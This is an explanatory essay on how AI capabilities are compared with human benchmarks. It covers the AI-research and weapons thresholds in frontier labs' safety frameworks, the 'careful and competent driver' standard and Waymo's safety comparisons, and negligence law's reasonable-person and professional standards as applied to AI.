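| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath | Every group |
| Fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles) | ARC-AGI-2 | Skilled generalists |
| Carrying out long tasks | Remote Labor Index | Skilled generalists, roughly |
| Older question-answering tests | OpenBookQA | Unclear, since nobody had tested recent models |

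The Lab expected models to match top performers in fluid intelligence by mid-2028 and to outperform committees of experts on long tasks by mid-2027. GPT-6 Astra came out a few days after that forecast and did so well on ARC-AGI-3 that mid-2028 may already be too late an estimate for fluid intelligence.

The revision is an improvement, but it needed strong assumptions. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and test had a score, so the Lab built into its statistical model the assumption that experts are at least as good as skilled generalists at everything. The calculation now rules out average humans coming out above experts. Even so, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. In those runs, AI models would soon pass every human group at long tasks but had not yet reached the average human in fluid intelligence.

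### Exceptional before typical

Models' abilities are so uneven that they can become exceptional at one kind of work before they reach typical human performance at another. In 2026, AI settled famous open problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes problem, which the best living mathematicians had been unable to solve. That November, the best model still failed more than half of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

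AI can match exceptional people on a difficult task while still falling short of human performance on a simpler one. Stanford HAI reports that Google's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The best model on a test of reading analogue clocks was right 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people. Robots succeeded at only 12% of real household tasks.

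A machine could therefore cross the human range quickly on every single task and still take a long time to cross it for a job. Suppose a translator's job has three parts, and a machine reaches each benchmark on these invented dates:

| Part of the job | Matches the typical translator | Matches the best translator |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting the translation | 2024 | 2025 |
| Checking legal terms | 2026 | 2028 |
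| Settling disputes with clients | 2032 | 2034 |

Each crossing from typical to exceptional performance takes only a year or two, as Yudkowsky's diagram might suggest. But the machine first matches a typical translator on one task ten years before it matches the best on all three. For the whole job, switching the benchmark from the typical translator to the best moves the forecast by two years, from 2032 to 2034. With the typical translator as the benchmark, switching from drafting alone to the whole job moves it by eight years, from 2024 to 2032.

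From 2025, an agency could have drafts as good as the best translator's if it can leave the disputes and legal checks to a person, but it would have to wait until 2032 if it needs one worker to do everything.

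## Human standards in AI safety policies and in law

People who write rules have to choose a human benchmark in advance, whereas a translation agency can pick whichever one suits its business and change it next year. The right choice depends on what the rule is for. If a rule is meant to stop amateurs from making weapons, its writers have to consider what amateurs can do. If it is meant to warn that AI is speeding up its own development, they need to consider the researchers who do that work now. A court deciding who should pay for a crash asks how a careful person would have driven.

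### Replacing AI researchers

AI companies publish safety frameworks that describe which capabilities would make a model dangerous and what the company will do once a model has them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all include a threshold for AI that does AI research, since such a system could improve faster than people can check it. The three companies compare the AI with different human researchers.

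Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose July version was still in force in December, uses the company's whole research staff as its human benchmark. A model crosses the threshold if it could fully replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five). Anthropic also treats the threshold as crossed if AI capabilities start to improve twice as fast, probably because of automation.

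Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" level if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what those researchers had in 2024. It reaches the "Critical" level if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months.

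The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets one threshold at a model that could do all the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at roughly the same total cost. A separate threshold covers AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate.

| Threshold | Researchers it refers to | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 wording | Entry-level | A written case that the company has dealt with the main risks from misaligned models |
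| OpenAI, High | One mid-career engineer per researcher | Stronger security |
| Google DeepMind | Any whole team | Stronger security and a review of the safety case |
| Anthropic, since July 2026 | The entire research staff | External review, extensive logging, security research and alignment tests |
| OpenAI, Critical | Better than any human scientist | A halt to development until adequate safeguards exist |

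A model that could replace a laboratory's whole staff would have to match a composite human with the skills of the best person in every specialty. It would also have to replace the few researchers who may contribute far more than their colleagues. A model could take over most of the laboratory's routine work long before that.

In March 2025, Anthropic split its AI research threshold into two, the lower of which was the ability to fully automate entry-level research. In February 2026, it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not have this ability, but said that ruling it out with confidence was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). Two weeks later it published a completely rewritten policy. The current version has no entry-level threshold, though it allows that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible.

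An entry-level researcher is a hard benchmark to apply. Laboratories hire beginners partly for what they will learn. A model can also write better code than any beginner but be worse at noticing that an experiment has gone wrong, so whether it has "automated the job" depends on which part of the job the tester cares about.

### Measuring the pace of progress

A threshold based on the pace of progress needs a baseline pace instead of a human benchmark. In an example from Anthropic's footnotes, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold a year, which together multiply a model's effective scale by 9. Doubling that pace would fit two years of progress into one, multiplying effective scale by 81. OpenAI's fivefold speed-up, if it lasted a whole year from the same baseline, would multiply it by 9⁵, or about 59,000.

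This is also different from doubling researchers' productivity. If every engineer gets an assistant as good as they are, the laboratory has twice as much labour but no more computing power for experiments, so progress may speed up far less than twofold. Readers found the February 2026 wording ambiguous on this point, and Anthropic clarified it in April. In July it added that the threshold doesn't cover cases where AI tools merely stop progress from slowing down. It admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

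The essay *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that a fivefold speed-up is too permissive a threshold and that OpenAI defines neither a "generational improvement" nor "several months". It proposes that development should halt when METR's 50% time horizon, measured by an independent body, passes two months. That would be easier to check, but it would rely on METR's human benchmark, which uses contractors who are new to the code. Using the times of people who maintain the code would delay the halt by several doublings of the time horizon.

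The two halves of Anthropic's threshold gave different results in November 2026. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company told investors on November 10 that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem close to replacing the research staff. A threshold based only on whether a model could replace staff would not yet have been met.

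The pace is also hard to measure. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by July 15. According to Zinner, METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed. No one can measure AI progress precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. Outsiders also can't check the November decision, because Anthropic has not published the forecasts behind it.

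### What a lower or higher bar triggers

A low threshold gives early warning, so companies usually attach modest requirements to it. OpenAI requires only tighter security when a model reaches High for self-improvement, and describes that level as the time to prepare for Critical. According to the post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the lower level is reasonable because models below it aren't frightening in this respect.

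A high bar can justify stopping work altogether. In August 2026 OpenAI paused work on its Astra model after finding that it might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). OpenAI also announced that it was rewriting its safety framework because, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds in a document that mostly dates from 2023. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) still included an assessment of "High" self-improvement.

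But a policy's strictness also depends on what the developer must do when a model reaches the threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that in the first version, Anthropic committed to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before models reached the next level. The present policy commits it to delay only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead over competitors or when those competitors all have strong safety measures. Crossing the threshold therefore has less drastic consequences now than it would have had in 2023. Anthropic argues that if it paused alone, the least careful developers could set the pace.

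One of those consequences has its own human benchmark. Anthropic plans to make its internal testers better at finding ways around its safeguards than all participants in its bug bounty programmes combined. This standard rises as more people take part, as does the pooled score in the FrontierMath contest.

Companies also use job titles for goals that have no safety consequences. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI said in September it had built an "automated research intern", defined as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. OpenAI's research organisation was then using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. That figure measures how heavily researchers use the agents, but not whether the agents help as much as a mid-career engineer would.

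### Novices and specialists in weapons thresholds

AI safety policies on biological and chemical weapons refer to both novices and experts. OpenAI asks whether a model meaningfully helps "novices", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, make a known threat. Anthropic asks much the same about people with, for example, an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. At the expert level, both companies are concerned with new threats. OpenAI asks whether a model could enable an expert to develop one, or could do all the work without people.

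Anthropic's upper threshold defines its human benchmark in unusual detail. A model crosses the threshold if a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities could use it in place of a specialist they would otherwise have to recruit from the few hundred best in the world.

The two questions need different tests. Suppose novices complete a harmless laboratory exercise 5% of the time with ordinary tools and 25% of the time with a model's help, while experts complete it 80% of the time. The model makes novices five times as likely to succeed, but they still do far worse than experts. People with a science degree far outnumber a group of a few hundred specialists, so even modest help for novices could greatly increase the number of people capable of causing harm.

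A different model might outscore experts on a written exam but hardly help novices, who lack the practical skills to act on its answers. It could still help a well-funded team that has those skills but lacks one scarce kind of knowledge. Evaluators would need to compare models with experts to detect this danger, and also test how much they help novices to detect the danger from the first model.

Both companies compare a model's help with that of tools from a fixed date, 2021 for OpenAI and 2023 for Anthropic's upper threshold. Using a fixed date shows how small gains add up over several models. If each new model raised novices' success rate by 5 points over the previous model, none would exceed a 10-point limit on the gain from one model to the next, but after five models the rate would have risen by 25 points.

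The companies' responses to crossing each line also differ. At the novice level, OpenAI requires stronger security and safeguards against misuse before release, while Anthropic keeps protections such as filters, access controls and rewards for people who find weaknesses. At the upper level, OpenAI would halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic would apply protections at least as strong as before to a wider range of uses and advise governments on early detection.

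The meaning of "expert" in a test report therefore matters, because a model that beats doctoral students has not necessarily matched any of those few hundred specialists. The STREAM reporting standard helps here by requiring testers to describe their participants. They must also describe the people who wrote the answer key or graded the responses, since a weak grader can mark a confident wrong answer as expert-level. STREAM doesn't set a minimum qualification, so a tester may still call graduate students experts, but readers can see this and discount the result.

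### The careful and competent driver

Lawmakers have gone further in setting a human standard for machines for driving than for any other activity. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to issue safety principles for self-driving vehicles. These must aim for the vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for Britain's roads to be safer overall than they would be without the vehicles.

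The Law Commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland, which advised on the law, had consulted on whether a vehicle should be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. The phrase in the Act was already familiar from criminal law. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, a person drives carelessly if they fall below the standard expected of a competent and careful driver, and dangerously if they fall far below it.

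The British government explained in 2022 that this standard is higher than the average driver's, because the average includes people who are tired, distracted or impaired by drink or drugs. Suppose careful drivers cover 95% of all miles and have one crash per million miles, while drunk or distracted drivers cover the other 5% and have ten per million miles. The average is then 1.45 crashes per million miles, so a machine that matched it would crash 45% more often than a careful driver.

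The actual gap depends on how severe the crash is. In the United States, crashes involving a drunk driver account for about 30% of road deaths but a much smaller share of minor collisions.

The careful and competent driver describes how people ought to drive. Regulators who want a number have to build a model of this driver, because even good drivers are sometimes careless and nobody can recruit a reference group who never are. A United Nations regulation on automated lane-keeping includes such a model for some motorway hazards. Its model driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge a risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. At 60 km/h, the car travels about 19 metres in that time. A system should avoid any crash that this driver would have avoided.

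The Act's second aim, safer roads overall, calls for a comparison with the whole driving population. A fleet could meet that aim by preventing many drunk-driving deaths and still fail the first aim by making mistakes that no sober person would make.

### Waymo's two comparisons

Waymo, the robotaxi company, has published comparisons with both kinds of driver. Kusano and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for Waymo, compared crashes involving its driverless cars over 56.7 million miles, up to January 2025, with those of human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes causing suspected serious injury or death, 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections.

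Serious crashes are rare, so the first of these figures is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 99%. Even the low end would beat the careful driver in the invented example, who has 31% fewer crashes than average. But that example doesn't separate serious crashes from minor ones, and alcohol is a factor in a far larger share of serious crashes, so the low end might not beat a real careful driver.

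Kusano and colleagues raised the injury rate for human drivers because police never hear about many minor crashes, whereas Waymo has to report its own. If they raised it too far, the comparison unfairly favours Waymo. They also limited the comparison to vehicles like Waymo's and to the kinds of roads it uses, because motorway miles are safer than city miles.

Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't depend on police reports. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), working with the insurer Swiss Re, counted 9 property claims and 2 injury claims against Waymo over 25.3 million miles. Ordinary drivers would have had about 78 and 26, so Waymo had 88% fewer property claims and 92% fewer injury claims. The reductions were nearly as large, at 86% and 90%, when Waymo was compared only with people driving recent cars, which have features such as automatic braking.

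For the second comparison, Waymo built NIEON, a model of a non-impaired driver whose eyes are always on the conflict. The model estimates when an attentive person would realise that something had gone wrong and how quickly they would then brake or swerve. In 2022 Scanlon and colleagues tested it on reconstructions of 16 fatal crashes in Arizona, putting it in the position of the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake. NIEON avoided 10 of the crashes (62.5%) and Waymo's software avoided 12 (75%). NIEON reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%, and Waymo's software by 93%.

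The always-attentive driver is clearly a much tougher benchmark than the people in the original crashes, who avoided none of them. Waymo avoided only two more crashes than that driver did. All 16 cases are also crashes that a real driver failed to avoid, so the test leaves out occasions when a person avoided a crash that the software might have had. The crash statistics include those occasions, which makes them stronger evidence that Waymo is safer than people in general. The simulations are more relevant to the British standard but are much weaker evidence.

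### Reasonable people and competent professionals

Negligence law decides when people must pay for harm they cause by carelessness. For almost two centuries, courts have asked whether the defendant took as much care as an imaginary "reasonable person" would have. This person is more careful than many real people, and defendants usually can't excuse themselves by saying they did their best. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), an English court held a learner driver to the standard of a competent, experienced one, even though she was having a lesson. By the same reasoning, a company couldn't defend a self-driving car by arguing that the technology is new.

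For skilled work, courts ask what a competent member of the profession would have done. *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957) established that English doctors need only ordinary professional skill and are generally not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepts. An influential American summary of the law, the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, rejects the most skilled practitioner as the standard, and also the average one, since requiring average skill would make about half of doctors negligent simply for practising.

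The legal standard is therefore closer to the minimally qualified candidate in a licensing exam than to a median employed worker. But a machine that matched the median doctor overall could still fall below that standard by missing an obvious fracture, because courts judge the care given to the individual patient rather than the overall record.

Widen and Koopman (2023) apply the reasonable-person standard to self-driving cars in *Winning the Imitation Game*. They argue that a "computer driver" should owe other road users the same duty of care as a human driver, with the manufacturer responsible for any breach. If the car runs over a pedestrian whom a careful person would have seen, the company shouldn't escape liability by showing that its fleet is safer on average. This seems fair to the victim, who gains nothing from crashes that the fleet avoided elsewhere. A negligence claim of this kind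 is also simpler than the usual product liability claim, in which the injured person may need expensive experts to find a defect in the software.

Manufacturers can face strict liability for defective products, meaning they pay even if they took proper care. In *The Reasonable Computer*, Abbott (2018) proposes that a company able to show its machine is safer on average than a reasonable person should face only a negligence claim, based on what the machine did. This would encourage companies to replace people with safer machines. Once such machines are common, Abbott would hold people to the standard of a "reasonable computer" too. A human driver might then have to pay for a crash that no careful human could have avoided.

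Writers on medical AI mostly apply the professional standard to the doctor who uses the machine. Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) argue that the law encourages doctors to follow standard care even when an AI system correctly recommends something unusual. A doctor who harms a patient by following the unusual advice may be liable, but is usually protected when following accepted practice.

Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau (2019) expect that protection to disappear if machines become clearly better at diagnosis. In *When AIs Outperform Doctors*, they argue that accepted practice would then include using the machine, and a hospital that relied on a human diagnosis could be negligent. They worry that doctors would lose the skill to check the machine's answers, and that there would be few new human diagnoses to train it on. They suggest changing the law to keep doctors involved.

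Chatbots that give advice directly raise a harder question, because it isn't obvious which profession's standard should apply to them. In *Philips v William Whiteley* (1938), an English court held that a jeweller who pierced a customer's ears had to be as careful as a reasonable jeweller, not a surgeon. A company could similarly argue that its general-purpose chatbot need not meet a doctor's standard when it gives medical advice. That argument would be much weaker if the company had advertised the chatbot as outperforming doctors.
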